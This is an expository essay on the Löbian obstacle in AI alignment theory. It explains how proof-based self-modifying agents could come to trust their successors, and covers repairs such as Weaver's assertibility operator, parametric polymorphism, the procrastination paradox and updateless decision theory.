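Demski and Garrabrant call the problem of how to reason about, and trust, agents much smarter than oneself Vingean reflection, after Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer who argued that we can't foresee what minds greater than ours will do. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff require their agents to follow a related rule, the Vingean principle. A₁ may make general statements about A₀'s actions, such as "for every b, if A₀ takes b, then A₀ has a proof that b leads to G", but its reasoning must not depend on knowing which b A₀ will take. The three-line argument follows this principle, whereas running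 A₀'s search in advance violates it. So A₁ needs line 2 for the kind of argument that would let it trust a cleverer successor.

### Safe changes that have no proof

The obstacle is easy to confuse with a milder and more familiar limitation. By Rice's theorem, no program can correctly decide, for every program it is given, whether that program will behave in a certain way. Any agent that insists on proofs will therefore reject some safe changes. This drawback is probably tolerable, because the agent only needs enough good changes that it can prove safe, and it can favour designs that are easy to reason about. Engineers regularly prove useful things about particular programs despite Rice's theorem.

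The Löbian obstacle is troubling largely because it affects even the most ordinary successor, an agent with the same goal, the same rule for acting and the same formal system. Suppose A₁ only wants to replace a slow sorting routine with a faster one. It may well be able to prove that the two routines give the same result for every list, and therefore that the new version will make the same choices as the old one would have. But this doesn't prove that those choices lead to G, because A₁ has no general proof that its own later choices will lead to G.

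An agent could require only a proof that the new version will do at least as well as the old one. For the sorting routine, it would then be enough to prove that the two versions always act alike. But this weaker standard works best when the change doesn't affect what the agent does. If the faster routine lets the new version complete searches that the old one would have abandoned, the new version will sometimes act on proofs that the old one would never have found. To show that these actions are improvements, the agent again has to assume that whatever the new version proves is true.

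### A chain of four systems

A₁ can prove only that if T's theorems about A₀'s actions are true, those actions will lead to G. Someone who already believes that T is sound might give A₁ the missing premise as extra axioms. A₁ would then have a stronger system than A₀, and Löb's theorem would no longer prevent it from proving that A₀'s actions will lead to G.

Four systems are enough to show what happens when we repeat this step. Let T₀ be PA plus axioms that describe the world. T₁ is T₀ plus the soundness schema for T₀, which contains every statement of the form □₀φ → φ. Likewise, T₂ is T₁ plus the soundness schema for T₁, and T₃ is T₂ plus the soundness schema for T₂. Four agents, A₃ to A₀, each use the system with the same number.

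- A₃ wants to build A₂. By reading A₂'s program, it proves that A₂ acts only on proofs in T₂. Its axioms include □₂(b → G) → (b → G) for every b, so it can conclude that whatever A₂ does leads to G. It builds A₂.
- A₂ approves A₁ in the same way, with the axioms in T₂ about proofs in T₁.
- A₁ approves A₀, with the axioms in T₁ about proofs in T₀.
- A₀ has no axioms about the soundness of T₀. It can still flip switches, but it can't use this argument to approve a successor with the same system.

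A₃ doesn't have to examine A₁ or A₀. Building A₁ is one of the actions open to A₂. A₂ will take it only after proving in T₂ that it leads to G, and A₃ accepts such proofs. A₃'s trust in A₂ therefore covers all the later generations, but the chain ends after three of them.

An agent in the chain also cannot approve one above it. Suppose T₂ could prove the soundness schema for T₃. One instance of the schema amounts to the statement that T₃ is consistent. T₃ contains all the axioms of T₂, so T₂ can prove that if T₃ is consistent, T₂ is too. T₂ would then prove its own consistency, which by Gödel's second theorem it can do only if it is inconsistent.

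Starting with a longer chain only postpones its end. Fallenstein and Soares take ZFC as T₀ and point out that an agent that starts with T₇ can rewrite itself only seven times before it reaches T₀. They don't find this particularly satisfactory. Combining T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on without end into a single system doesn't help either. An agent that uses the combined system can prove the soundness schema for each system on the list, but it has to choose one of them for its successor. If it chooses T₁₀₀₀, only a thousand rewrites remain. Logicians can continue the list beyond the combined system, using numbers called infinite ordinals, but a decreasing sequence of ordinals always ends after finitely many steps.

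Each successor can also prove less mathematics than its predecessor. For example, T₁ proves that T₀ is consistent, which T₀ doesn't prove. A more natural case is the hydra game, in which a player cuts heads off a branching monster that grows new ones according to a fixed rule. The player always wins eventually, whichever heads they cut. PA can prove this for hydras of any particular height, but not for all heights at once. PA together with its soundness schema can, if the schema is the version that covers all cases in one sentence. It proves that PA has a proof for each height, then uses the schema to conclude that the player wins at every height. If an agent using this system builds a successor that uses only PA, the successor can't prove the theorem, although the agent presumably wanted a successor that could prove more.

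### An agent that wants more axioms

*Löbstacle*, an article on Arbital, a website that explained mathematics and AI alignment, describes an agent D₁ that hopes to add axioms to its system so that it can prove more. D₂ is the agent that would result. Since an agent with an inconsistent system could justify any action, D₁ first has to prove that D₂'s system is consistent.

This is weaker than line 2, but D₁ still can't prove it. Every axiom of D₁ is also an axiom of D₂, so any contradiction in D₁'s system would also be a contradiction in D₂'s, and D₁ can prove this fact if its system includes PA. So if D₁ could prove that D₂ is consistent, it could also prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out unless D₁ is inconsistent. The argument doesn't depend on what the new axioms say, so it applies even when they are obviously true.

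Arbital concludes that such an agent will only build successors that are strictly weaker than itself. This is a little too strong, because two systems can differ without either containing the other. Readers of *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* raised this point about a footnote in the draft. One gave the example of Robinson arithmetic, which is roughly PA without induction, with "PA is consistent" added as an axiom. This system proves PA's consistency in one line, but it can't prove everything that PA proves.

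Another reader wondered whether two agents could use this to get around the obstacle, with each proving almost everything the other proves, including the other's consistency, but not its own consistency. JoshuaZ, who had given the Robinson example, replied that this can't work, and the reader withdrew the suggestion. Suppose that systems A and B both include PA and that each proves the other consistent. A can reason that if A contained a contradiction, B could check the proof of it and so prove A inconsistent. But B also proves A consistent, so B would contradict itself. Since A proves that B is consistent, it can conclude that A is consistent too. A has then proved its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent.

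### Ten dollars to destroy itself

An agent that never changes its own code still has to rely on its later self, which reasons the same way it does. Fallenstein and Soares include this case in their model, where keeping the same code is one of the agent's options for what to run next.

In the discussion of *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, a commenter asked for concrete cases in which Löb's theorem might cause problems for an agent. Paul Christiano gave the example of an agent that is offered ten dollars to destroy itself. Wei Dai, another participant, had explained that an agent that relies on proofs has trouble turning down such an offer because it can't prove that it won't later do something worse than doing nothing.

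Suppose that an agent chooses the option with the highest payoff it can prove it will get. If it destroys itself, it gets ten dollars and does nothing afterwards, which is easy to prove. If it carries on, it will earn a thousand dollars, because it will only take actions that it has proved to be profitable. But to count on the thousand dollars now, it has to show that those later proofs can be trusted. It can't rule out that its system is inconsistent, in which case it might one day prove, falsely, that some ruinous action is the best one available, such as blowing up the Earth, which was Wei Dai's example. As long as any such action is within reach, the agent can't prove that carrying on is worth even ten dollars, so it chooses to destroy itself.

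The criteria in the 2013 paper have a simpler problem. They accept "nothing happens" as an outcome, so they permit an agent to destroy itself. Yudkowsky replied that this leniency is a separate issue from Christiano's example, in which the agent's distrust of its own later reasoning forces it to destroy itself.

Wei Dai thought this problem came from making decisions purely by proof and had little to do with self-modification. He seems right, but that makes the obstacle broader, because even an agent that never rewrites itself has to plan. Elsewhere in the discussion, he said that an agent with this problem can't do even the simplest kind of planning, since it can't predict that its future selves won't do something crazy. The agent could still choose all its future moves today, prove that the whole sequence leads to G, and then carry it out mechanically, but it couldn't act on anything it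 worked out along the way.

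## Can a logic-based agent be changed so that it trusts itself?

The simplest repair is to let the agent believe, without proof, that its formal system is sound. People seem to do something similar when they act on their own reasoning, which nobody has proved to be reliable in general.

Morgan Rogers defends this repair in the forum post *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*. The symbols of a formal system have no meaning by themselves, so whether its theorems are true depends on how the agent connects the symbols to the world. A chess program that lacks the rule for castling can follow its rules of inference perfectly and still reach false conclusions about a game. Logic alone can't rule out such a mismatch. Rogers compares this to David Hume's problem of induction, which is that we have no purely logical grounds for our expectations about what our actions will cause. On this view, any agent that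 acts on its proofs must already believe that its system is sound, and this belief lies outside the system. Because the belief covers every valid proof in the system, whoever found it, the agent can rely on its successor's proofs as much as on its own.

In the comments, Abram Demski asked what such an agent would do differently. Let T be the agent's system, and let T⁺ be T plus the soundness schema for T. If the belief affects what the agent does, the agent in effect acts on T⁺. It can then trust an agent that acts on proofs in T. But its later self holds the same belief and so also acts on T⁺, which can't prove its own soundness schema. The agent has only moved one step up the chain of systems described in the previous section. Adding a belief that covers itself, such as "T together with this belief is sound", as an axiom would make the system inconsistent. If the belief doesn't affect what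 the agent does, the agent still faces the original obstacle.

Rogers answered that the successor's beliefs don't matter as long as it acts only on proofs in T. Both agents could believe T⁺ but act only on proofs in T. Demski objected to both ways of applying this restriction. If only the successor is restricted to T, the builder has made it weaker than itself, which he likened to a "frontal lobotomy". If the builder is restricted too, it can't justify building the successor.

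The two then argued about the word "trust". Rogers held that any definition on which an agent fails to trust itself must be a bad one. Demski took trusting an agent to mean being willing to hand it critical tasks, and he argued that if logic-based agents can't do this with agents like themselves, the flaw is in the agents. Much later, Demski conceded that he had been wrong to insist on a definition that makes the obstacle unavoidable. He added that the 2013 paper says only that Löb's theorem *seems* to present an obstacle, and that he still hadn't understood Rogers's approach.

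Demski's concession was generous, but his original question is still unanswered. Rogers accepted the proofs in the 2013 paper and disputed only their relevance, but he never gave a full rule for when the agent may build a successor. A belief in soundness can help only through such a rule. One possible rule would let the agent build any agent that provably follows the same rule, including this permission. The agent would then never have to prove anything sound, but each agent could hand the task to another, and the task might never get done. Subtler repairs can fail in the same way, as the procrastination paradox shows.

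Rogers's idea does work in a narrower case, in which the second agent only searches for proofs and the first one acts on them.

### Acting on the knowledge that a proof exists

Nik Weaver analyses this case in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*. A machine M is allowed to take an action once it has proved φ. It builds an assistant to look for a proof in the same system, and the assistant reports that it has found one. M now knows that φ is provable (□φ), but it can't conclude φ. It has to fetch the proof and check it line by line, although it already knows how the check will turn out. The same problem can arise without an assistant if a short argument shows that a proof of φ exists but the proof itself is astronomically long.

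Both cases are easily repaired by letting □φ permit whatever φ permits. This changes the agent's rule for acting but not its axioms, so Löb's theorem doesn't prevent it. It is also a precise version of what Rogers wanted.

Weaver gives two further cases in which the easy repair fails. In the first, which he calls reflectively coherent trust, the action requires a general statement, "for all n, φ(n)". M can prove that every single instance is provable, but it can't prove the general statement. This happens when φ(n) is "n is not the code of a proof of a contradiction". M can reason as follows about any n:

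1. If n is not the code of such a proof, a finite calculation confirms this, so φ(n) is provable.
2. If n is the code of such a proof, the system is inconsistent and proves everything, including φ(n).
3. Either way, φ(n) is provable.

However, the general statement amounts to the consistency of M's system, which M can't prove. The easy repair would require a proof that the general statement is provable, but M has only shown that each instance is provable.

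The other case is disjunctive trust, in which M proves "φ or □φ" and either half would permit the action, but M proves neither. For example, PA proves "PA is consistent, or PA proves that PA is consistent", because an inconsistent system proves everything. If PA is sound, it proves neither half.

Treating every □φ as φ does not solve the problem, because Weaver shows that this turns some true statements into false ones. For example, PA proves "if PA proves its own consistency, then PA proves 0 = 1", which is Gödel's second theorem. Without the references to provability, this becomes "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1".

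His own solution adds a new symbol to the system. We can write it as W, so that Wφ means "φ is assertible", or roughly that φ has a perfect rational justification. (Weaver writes it as a box, which would be confusing here.) These are the most important of its axioms:

1. φ → Wφ. Whatever is true is assertible.
2. W(φ → ψ) → (Wφ → Wψ).
3. "For all n, Wφ(n)" is equivalent to W(for all n, φ(n)).

The first axiom makes sense if, like Weaver, we read truth as constructive mathematics does, where claiming φ means claiming a justification for it. Another axiom states that all the main axioms are assertible. The system can then prove, by induction on the lines of a proof, the single general statement that everything it proves is assertible (□φ → Wφ for every φ). Löb's theorem doesn't forbid this, because the conclusion is Wφ and not φ.

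Weaver leaves out Wφ → φ because it would make the system inconsistent. Consider a sentence λ that is equivalent to "λ is not assertible". If λ holds, it is not assertible, but axiom 1 implies that it is, so the system proves ¬λ. With Wλ → λ, the system could infer from ¬λ that λ is not assertible. This is λ itself, which contradicts ¬λ. For a similar reason, Weaver does not assume that every statement containing W is either true or false.

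Finally, he changes the rule for acting so that Wφ permits whatever φ permits. This handles all four cases. A proof of □φ gives Wφ. If every instance φ(n) is provable, then each is assertible, and by axiom 3 so is the general statement. "φ or □φ" gives "Wφ or Wφ", which is equivalent to Wφ.

The drawback is that the agent now acts on statements it hasn't shown to be true. Weaver proves that this is harmless if the original system of arithmetic is sound, because the extended system then never proves Wφ for a false arithmetical sentence φ. Consistency alone isn't enough. PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" is consistent, but if we start from it, the extended system proves W(0 = 1), and the agent may do anything that 0 = 1 would permit. The agent can't rule this out from within the system, because the axioms for W remain consistent even if every sentence counts as assertible. The designers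 still have to assume soundness, but they have built that assumption into the rule for acting, where Löb's theorem causes no problem. This seems a worthwhile tradeoff for an agent with a proof-finding assistant.

Weaver points out that approving a successor is harder, because M can accept a report about one particular sentence, but a builder has to approve in advance every judgement its successor might act on. One way to avoid this is to let the second agent think but not act. For a machine that rewrites itself, this could mean protecting the parts of its code that control its actions.

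### Levels of trust that never run out

The chain of agents in the previous section ended because each successor used a system one level lower, and T₀ was the lowest. In their 2013 paper, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff tried to remove the bottom level. According to Weaver, the paper gives two ways to construct an infinite sequence of agents in which each agent can justify activating the next and the agents' deductive power never falls below a minimum fixed at the start.

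One approach uses an infinitely descending sequence of systems, in which T₁ proves T₂ sound, T₂ proves T₃ sound, and so on. The first system proves everything that the later ones prove. If T₂ proves φ, T₁ can confirm by calculation that the proof exists, and since T₁ proves T₂ sound, it can conclude φ. So no agent is mathematically stronger than its predecessor, although the agents never run out of successors.

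The other approach, called parametric polymorphism, lets all the agents use the same system and replaces the fixed level of trust with a symbol, κ, which stands for some unspecified number. A simplified version shows how this can work. Add κ to the language of PA, with the following axiom for every formula φ(x):

$$(\kappa > 0 \text{ and } \Box\varphi(\kappa)) \to \varphi(\kappa - 1)$$

The box means provability in the same enlarged system. If φ doesn't mention κ, the axiom becomes "if κ > 0, then □φ → φ", which is the system's own soundness schema with a condition attached. If the system could prove κ > 0, it would be inconsistent by Löb's theorem. It can't prove this, because the axioms don't rule out κ = 0.

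We can check from outside the system that its axioms are true whatever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, the axioms hold trivially because their condition fails, so everything the system proves is true for κ = 0. If κ is 1, the axiom requires only that φ(0) is true whenever the system proves φ(κ), which we have just shown. So everything the system proves is also true for κ = 1, and the same argument works for 2, 3 and every other number.

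Suppose the goal is that nothing ever goes wrong. An agent at time t may act only if it proves that its action keeps things safe up to time t + κ. Since κ could be any number, such a proof covers the whole future. Now the agent considers building a successor, which will act at time t + 1 under the same rule:

1. The successor will act only if the system proves that its action keeps things safe up to time t + 1 + κ.
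2. If κ > 0, the axiom lets the builder conclude this with κ − 1 in place of κ. The successor's action keeps things safe up to time t + 1 + κ − 1, which is t + κ.
3. If κ = 0, the builder needs safety only up to the present, which it can check directly.

The builder can therefore approve its successor. The successor has the same system and the same rule, so it can approve another agent in the same way, and this can continue indefinitely. The axiom lowers κ by one each generation, but the passage of time makes up for the loss.

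A similar rule works for goals with a deadline, such as having the lamp on by noon. Each agent proves that if κ is larger than the number of steps left before noon, the lamp will be on in time. Its successor has one step fewer to go, which again makes up for the lost unit of κ. But if the goal is only that the lamp comes on someday, the method fails because there is no countdown to match the falling κ. In computer science terms, the method works for safety properties (something bad never happens) and for deadlines, but not for open-ended liveness properties (something good eventually happens).

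Weaver offers a related construction with his symbol W. Agent M₁ may act once it has proved that its action makes the goal G assertible κ₁ times over, written as G with κ₁ copies of W in front. Each later agent needs one copy fewer than the agent before it, so κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, κ₂ = κ₃ + 1, and so on without end. M₁ can prove that M₂ acts only on a proof of G with κ₂ copies of W. Whatever the system proves is assertible, which adds one more W and brings the total to κ₂ + 1 = κ₁. So M₁ may activate M₂, provided it can also prove that M₂ will then do something.

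These κs cannot be ordinary numbers, because a sequence of ordinary numbers that falls by one at each step reaches zero. Weaver suggested thinking of κ₁ as an unspecified, very large number. He found the same "nonstandard flavor" in the 2013 constructions and doubted that it could be avoided without fundamentally changing the description of the problem. Attaching times to the goal, as in the simplified version above, is arguably such a change.

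In 2015, Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar took the approach from pen and paper to HOL4, a program that checks proofs in higher-order logic (HOL). They assumed the existence of a large cardinal, an infinite set so big that HOL can't prove there is one, and used it to construct inside HOL a model of HOL itself, a mathematical structure in which its axioms are true. HOL's rules preserve truth in that structure, so whatever HOL proves is true there, and their program shows that a given φ means the same thing inside the structure and outside it. Together these give □φ → φ, assuming the large cardinal exists. For programs that replace themselves, Fallenstein and Kumar assumed an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals and let the choice of model vary, much as κ varies in parametric polymorphism. Their work shows that existing software can handle this kind of self-reference, but it still needs an assumption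 that the system can't prove.

### The button that nobody presses

Repairs can also give an agent too much trust. Fallenstein and Soares showed that, in their model, naive approaches either run into the Löbian obstacle, so that the agent can't justify even obviously safe rewrites, or let the agent put off an important task forever. Putting the task off forever is known as the procrastination paradox.

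Imagine an endless series of agents, one for each moment 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each can press a button or leave it alone, and the goal is that somebody presses it at some time. Agent n uses the system Tₙ, which proves that the next agent's system is sound, as in a descending sequence. All the agents follow the same rule. If an agent can prove that a later agent will press the button, it leaves the button alone, and otherwise it presses. This looks sensible, since the goal needs only one press. Agent 1 reasons:

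1. Agent 2 will either press the button or leave it alone.
2. If agent 2 presses it, a later agent than me has pressed it.
3. If agent 2 leaves it alone, then by the rule, T₂ proves that some agent after agent 2 will press it.
4. T₂ is sound, so some agent after agent 2 will press it.
5. Either way, a later agent than me will press the button.

So agent 1 leaves the button alone. Agent 2 reasons in the same way about agent 3, agent 3 about agent 4, and so on. Nobody ever presses the button. (A real program could never finish searching through all proofs, so it couldn't follow the rule exactly. The argument needs only the fact that a certain proof exists.)

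Each agent has proved that a later one will press the button, and all these theorems are false. So none of the systems is sound, although each proves the next one sound. The general result, which Yudkowsky's *The Procrastination Paradox* calls the Procrastination Theorem, is due to Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong. If each system in an infinite series extends PA and proves the next one sound, then all of them have only nonstandard models. A nonstandard model satisfies the axioms but contains extra "numbers" that come after all the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. In such a model some agent does press the button, but its number is one of the extra ones, so its turn never comes.

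The systems can be unsound in this way without being inconsistent. For each particular agent, PA can confirm by calculation that the agent has the proof that makes it leave the button alone. So T₁ proves "agent 2 doesn't press", "agent 3 doesn't press", and so on for each later agent, but also "some later agent presses". Any finite number of these statements could be true together, so an agent that searched its system for contradictions might never find one.

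How much harm this does depends on the goal. Suppose a consistent system that includes PA proves that a reactor in a fully described, deterministic world never overheats. If the reactor did overheat at step 500, the system could also prove that by calculating the first 500 steps, and would be inconsistent. So the theorem must be true, even if the system is unsound in other respects. The same reasoning applies to any failure that would show up at a definite step. But a consistent system could still prove, falsely, that something will eventually happen, because no finite calculation refutes that. If the goal has a deadline, the proof can again be trusted, because calculating up to the deadline shows whether the goal is met.

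A commenter on the post *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* said the agents' mistake was recursion without a base case. Each agent's conclusion rests on the next agent's, and nothing supports the whole series. If the universe is finite, the last agent has no successor to rely on and presses the button. The same happens if the first agent gives its successors a countdown that has to end. The diagnosis is correct, but either base case brings back the chain of systems that runs out.

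The post replaces proof with probability and gets the same failure. It uses a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about the probable output of programs, including programs that consult the oracle. An agent must press if the probability that a later agent presses is below 1, and otherwise it may press or not. The oracle must then give probability 1 to a press by agent n or a later agent, for every n. If it gave a lower probability for some n, the probability of a press after agent n would also be below 1, so agent n would have to press, making a press certain and contradicting the lower probability. But nothing requires any particular agent to press, so the oracle's answers are consistent with no agent ever pressing.

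Some readers of *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* doubted that the paradox matters, since it seems impossible in real life to pass a task on forever. One wrote that it was hard to take seriously intuitively, because so many methods of reasoning fail in infinite situations. The best defence this reader could find was in a later paper by Fallenstein and Soares, which MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced as "Vingean Reflection". It argues that a person sees at once that the only way to get the button pressed is to press it. A formal model that doesn't capture this leaves out something about good reasoning, and we don't know what else the omission might affect.

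Fallenstein suggested allowing only goals whose achievement depends little on sufficiently late actions. Agents would then do worse by delaying, and it might be possible to prove that they choose well. But this restriction excludes some goals that people care about. A commenter asked whether a wonderful civilisation that lasted for a finite time and then died could ever be almost as good as one that lasted indefinitely, however long that finite time was.

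The readers seem right that a real agent is unlikely to pass a task down an infinite line of successors. The paradox is more useful as a test for proposed repairs, because it shows that a design can tile, with every agent approving the next, and still fail to do what it was built for.

### Agents that have no reason to rewrite themselves

In *Understanding Trust* (March 2025), Demski and colleagues no longer require an agent to prove its successor safe. Instead, they say an agent trusts a later version of itself if, given the chance to modify that version, it doesn't prefer to. Trust is always relative to a list of possible modifications. Their agents maximise expected utility. Armstrong had already observed that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, though he gave no positive result about tiling.

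Many ordinary decision rules fail this test. Suppose someone who can predict you perfectly tosses a fair coin. On heads, they ask you for 10 dollars. On tails, they give you 100 dollars, but only if you would have paid on heads. Before the toss, you would want to be someone who pays, because this is worth 45 dollars on average. Once you have seen heads, paying only loses you 10 dollars. An agent that decides by its latest information would refuse, so before the toss it would want to rewrite itself into an agent that pays.

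Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed, removes this conflict. It evaluates every action by the probabilities the agent had at the start, before it observed anything. In the version called UDT 1.1, the agent chooses a complete policy π, which assigns an action to every possible observation:

$$\pi^* := \arg\max_{\pi} E_p(u \mid \pi^* = \pi)$$

Here u is the agent's utility, p gives its starting probabilities, and π* is the policy it actually follows. The agent picks the policy with the highest expected utility conditional on following it.

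Demski and colleagues prove that such an agent never strictly prefers a policy that involves rewriting itself, provided the world is "fair", meaning that the outcome depends only on the agent's outward behaviour, not on how it thinks. For every policy that includes self-modification, another produces the same outward behaviour without it. For example, a robot could pretend to solder its own circuits and then behave as though it had. In a fair world, the two policies have the same expected utility.

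The result is easy to prove because the agent barely has to trust itself. It settles its response to every observation in one enormous calculation, so it never relies on a decision it can't foresee. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying and point to the Vingean principle, which requires an agent to approve later decisions without knowing what they will be.

The earlier version, UDT 1.0, comes closer to this. After an observation o, it chooses only the action for o and remains uncertain about its other choices:

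$$\pi^*(o) := \arg\max_{a} E_p(u \mid \pi^*(o) = a)$$

But it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent has to choose between a red and a green button twice. Before the second choice, we erase its memory of the first and tell it that this is the second choice. It gets 10 dollars for choosing green both times, 5 dollars for choosing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other self will probably choose red, it chooses red too. An agent with this problem has a reason to turn itself into a UDT 1.1 agent.

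To prove that UDT 1.0 tiles, Demski and colleagues therefore assume that the agent faces no such traps. This means that if a policy is at least as good overall as the one the agent follows, the agent must also judge each of that policy's actions, on its own, to be at least as good. Given this assumption and fairness, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. They call the assumption "bold and unjustifiable" because it comes close to assuming that the agent believes its own decisions are good.

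They then try to replace it with more specific assumptions. Each self-modification may fix only one other choice and can't force further modifications. Fixing a choice must be worth exactly as much to the agent as learning that it will make that choice anyway. The remaining assumption, which they call "Faith in Joint Argmax", concerns two choices that the agent makes after different observations. Roughly, the agent must expect to do at least as well if its other choice is whatever the best joint plan recommends as it would with any particular pair of actions it could name, even though it hasn't worked out what the plan recommends.

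This resembles the soundness schema in that the agent accepts the result of a calculation before seeing it, but Löb's theorem doesn't turn this kind of acceptance into a contradiction. Demski and colleagues present their results as mathematical sketches and say that tiling theorems are still far from offering significant practical advice. Their theorems allow any utility function that meets the assumptions, so they aren't limited to all-or-nothing goals. But an agent that meets the assumptions already trusts its own later calculations, and the theorems don't explain what would justify that trust.

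## Why do researchers apply these models to any intelligence that can reason?

Almost nobody expects a future AI to act only on proofs in Peano arithmetic. The Löbian obstacle matters outside mathematics only if logic-based agents have something important in common with other reasoners. The claim that they do, the universality claim, comes in three strengths:

- The strong claim is that every reasoner is in effect a formal system, so theorems about formal systems apply to it directly.
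- The middle claim is that any sufficiently capable reasoner meets the conditions of Löb's theorem closely enough to face the obstacle, or something very like it.
- The weak claim is that logic is just the easiest place to find problems that every capable reasoner will meet in some form.

### Who claims what

The strong claim is hard to find in print. The logician Raymond Smullyan came close in 1986, when he wrote of a "complete parallelism" between logicians who believe things and systems that prove things, but he was writing about idealised logicians, not everyone who reasons. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) quotes his remark. In the online discussion of the 2013 draft on tiling agents, one commenter said the concepts a mind creates fall under mathematical logic, even if the mind didn't use logic to create them. A mathematician replied that they also fall under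 particle physics and neurobiology, and asked why we should single out logic. The commenter answered that logic lets us prove theorems about whatever concepts a future AI comes up with.

Yudkowsky made no such claim in that discussion. He wanted a simple formalism that made one difficulty precise. He said the paper did not mean that the Gödelian difficulty would block AI, or that a realistic agent would be a scaled-up logic-based agent with some probabilities added.

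MIRI rejected the strong claim in 2016. The Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker considering MIRI for funding, had asked twelve anonymous reviewers to assess some of MIRI's recent papers. One reviewer thought MIRI believed that robust reasoning will be analogous to logical reasoning, so that whatever prevents proofs will also hinder practical reasoners. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, answered that the systems MIRI had in mind needn't resemble theorem provers any more than humans do. Practical advanced AI, he wrote, "will almost certainly not be logic-based". But he expected any artificial general intelligence to face some problems where it must manage uncertainty because it can't work out all the consequences of what it knows.

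The middle claim has more support. Demski and Garrabrant describe the obstacle without mentioning proofs. They say that agents are inconsistent if they trust their future selves because they trust the output of their own reasoning. Taken literally, this covers most people. But they also say that the results so far apply only to limited kinds of decision procedure, such as agents that aim for a fixed threshold of acceptability. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the obstacle to current kinds of AI system, lists it among the formal limits on self-improvement, and settles for approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. The theorem it relies on is about consistent formal systems, so applying it to a language model requires something like the middle claim as an extra premise.

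The fullest statement of the reasons is in MIRI's technical agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014). Soares and Fallenstein say there that they focus on problems "faced by almost any sufficiently advanced AI system". They are describing the whole agenda, which ranges from decision theory to the correction of flawed AI systems, so this is not the middle claim, though it sounds like it. They are more careful about the Löbian obstacle itself. They write that high-confidence reasoning in critical situations "may require something akin to formal verification", so logic seems to them a good starting point. They expect readers to object that the results are artifacts of logic, and reply that many of the obstacles carry over to early probabilistic logics.

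Most of MIRI's other statements make only the weak claim. In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares say real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs, but consider proof the best formal model of abstract reasoning available at the time. In their earlier paper on self-improving agents, they call the assumption of formal logic unrealistic, but think many features of their analysis will likely have analogues in other frameworks.

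### What follows from being a program

The usual argument that the Löbian obstacle applies to every reasoner starts from computability. An AI is a program, and arithmetic can describe any program, so theorems about arithmetic must apply to the AI.

Both premises are true, and one limit does follow for every program that answers yes-or-no questions. The diagonal lemma gives us a sentence D that is equivalent to "the program does not say yes to D". If the program says yes to D, then D is false and the program has accepted a falsehood. If it doesn't, then D is true and the program has missed a truth. This argument assumes nothing about how the program works, so it covers a neural network as well as a theorem prover. Self-reference of this kind doesn't even need a formal system. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) builds its constructions on Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard tool for writing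 programs whose behaviour depends on their own descriptions. Soares made the same general point to the reviewers: "Diagonalization isn't specific to logic-based systems". (Diagonalization is the technique behind such self-referential constructions.)

But an error or a gap about one odd sentence is a much smaller problem than the Löbian obstacle, which leaves an agent unable to trust its own conclusions in general. The argument for the obstacle requires the agent's beliefs to behave like the theorems of a formal system, and being a program doesn't guarantee that they do.

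Suppose a program accepts a sentence exactly when it appears in a certain encyclopaedia. PA can describe this program completely. If the encyclopaedia contains A and "if A, then B", but not B, the program accepts the first two sentences but not the third, so its conclusions are not closed under deduction. If an editor adds the sentence "Everything in this encyclopaedia is true", the program accepts that too, and nothing else changes. But if we gave PA an axiom stating that PA together with that same axiom is sound, the result would be inconsistent. The program avoids this problem because it never infers anything from the sentence asserting its soundness.

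We could treat every logical consequence of the sentences the program accepts as one of its beliefs. If a program can list the accepted sentences, another can list their consequences, and the result is a formal system in a broad sense. But we constructed this system, and it may describe the reasoner very badly. A writer may believe each sentence in their long book and also believe, from experience with long books, that at least one sentence is wrong. These beliefs can't all be true, so every sentence follows logically from them, including "zero equals one", which a sensible writer doesn't believe.

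So the strong claim confuses being describable in a formal system with reasoning like one. Arithmetic can describe every program, including those that run thermostats or play chess. Löb's theorem restricts what a system can prove about its own proofs, and it applies to a program only if that program's conclusions have the structure the theorem requires.

### The conditions on a believer

We can write Bφ for "the agent believes φ" and list what that structure is:

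1. *Its conclusions are computably listable.* Some program could list everything the agent will ever conclude. "The agent believes φ" is then a statement about a computation, which arithmetic can express. The set of all truths of arithmetic fails this condition, and by Tarski's theorem arithmetic has no formula for it.
2. *Its beliefs are closed under inference.* The agent believes the basic truths of logic and arithmetic. If it believes A and "if A, then C", it also believes C, and it believes that it works this way.
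3. *It can describe itself.* It has sentences about its own beliefs, including, for any φ, a sentence ψ that it believes to be equivalent to Bψ → φ.
4. *It accepts its own acceptances.* If it believes A, it also believes BA. And it believes the general rule BA → BBA, which philosophers call positive introspection.

The last three are the diagonal lemma and the derivability conditions with belief in place of provability. An agent that satisfies them can trust itself about φ only if it already believes φ.

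To see what goes wrong, suppose that such an agent trusts itself about a lamp. It believes "if I believe that the lamp is on, then the lamp is on". Now let ψ be the sentence "if I believe this sentence, then the lamp is on". The agent reasons:

1. Suppose I believe ψ.
2. Then I also believe that I believe ψ, by positive introspection.
3. ψ states that if I believe ψ, the lamp is on. I put these two beliefs together and infer that the lamp is on. So I believe that the lamp is on.
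4. When I believe that the lamp is on, it is on.
5. So if I believe ψ, the lamp is on. But this is just what ψ states, so I now believe ψ.
6. I notice that I believe ψ. By step 5, the lamp is on.

The agent has reached this conclusion without looking at the lamp, and it could have reached any other conclusion in the same way.

The argument for the middle claim is short, but I don't think it can support a claim about all reasoners.

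An agent runs into the Löbian obstacle even if it draws only the few consequences of its beliefs that the argument uses, and a capable reasoner can surely draw those.

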